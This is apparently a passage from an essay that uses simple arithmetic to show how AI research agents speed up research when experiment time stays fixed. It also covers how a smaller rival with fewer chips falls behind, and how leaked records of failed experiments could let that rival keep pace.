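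Suppose researchers ordinarily spend 80% of their time thinking and programming and 20% waiting for experiments. If agents do the thinking and programming ten times as fast but experiments take as long as before, an ordinary year's progress takes 28% of a year: 8% for thinking and programming and 20% for experiments. Research is then about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could only make it five times as fast. At 3.6 times the speed, the follower relying on leaks would be 1.8 ordinary years behind instead of five, and the fixed hoard would last about 15 weeks instead of five.

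Scarce chips hurt a smaller rival more. Suppose the follower's agents are as fast as the leader's, but it has half as many chips for experiments, so its experiments take twice as long. The follower then needs 48% of a year to make an ordinary year's progress, while the leader needs 28%. The follower therefore takes more than 1.7 years to match each year of the leader's work, and its six-month delay grows by over eight months a year.

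In that situation, leaks matter again even to a rival that has fully automated its research. If leaked records from the leader showed which experiments had failed, and this let the rival skip half of its own experiments, the rival would make an ordinary year's progress in 28% of a year and could keep pace with the leader on half the chips.
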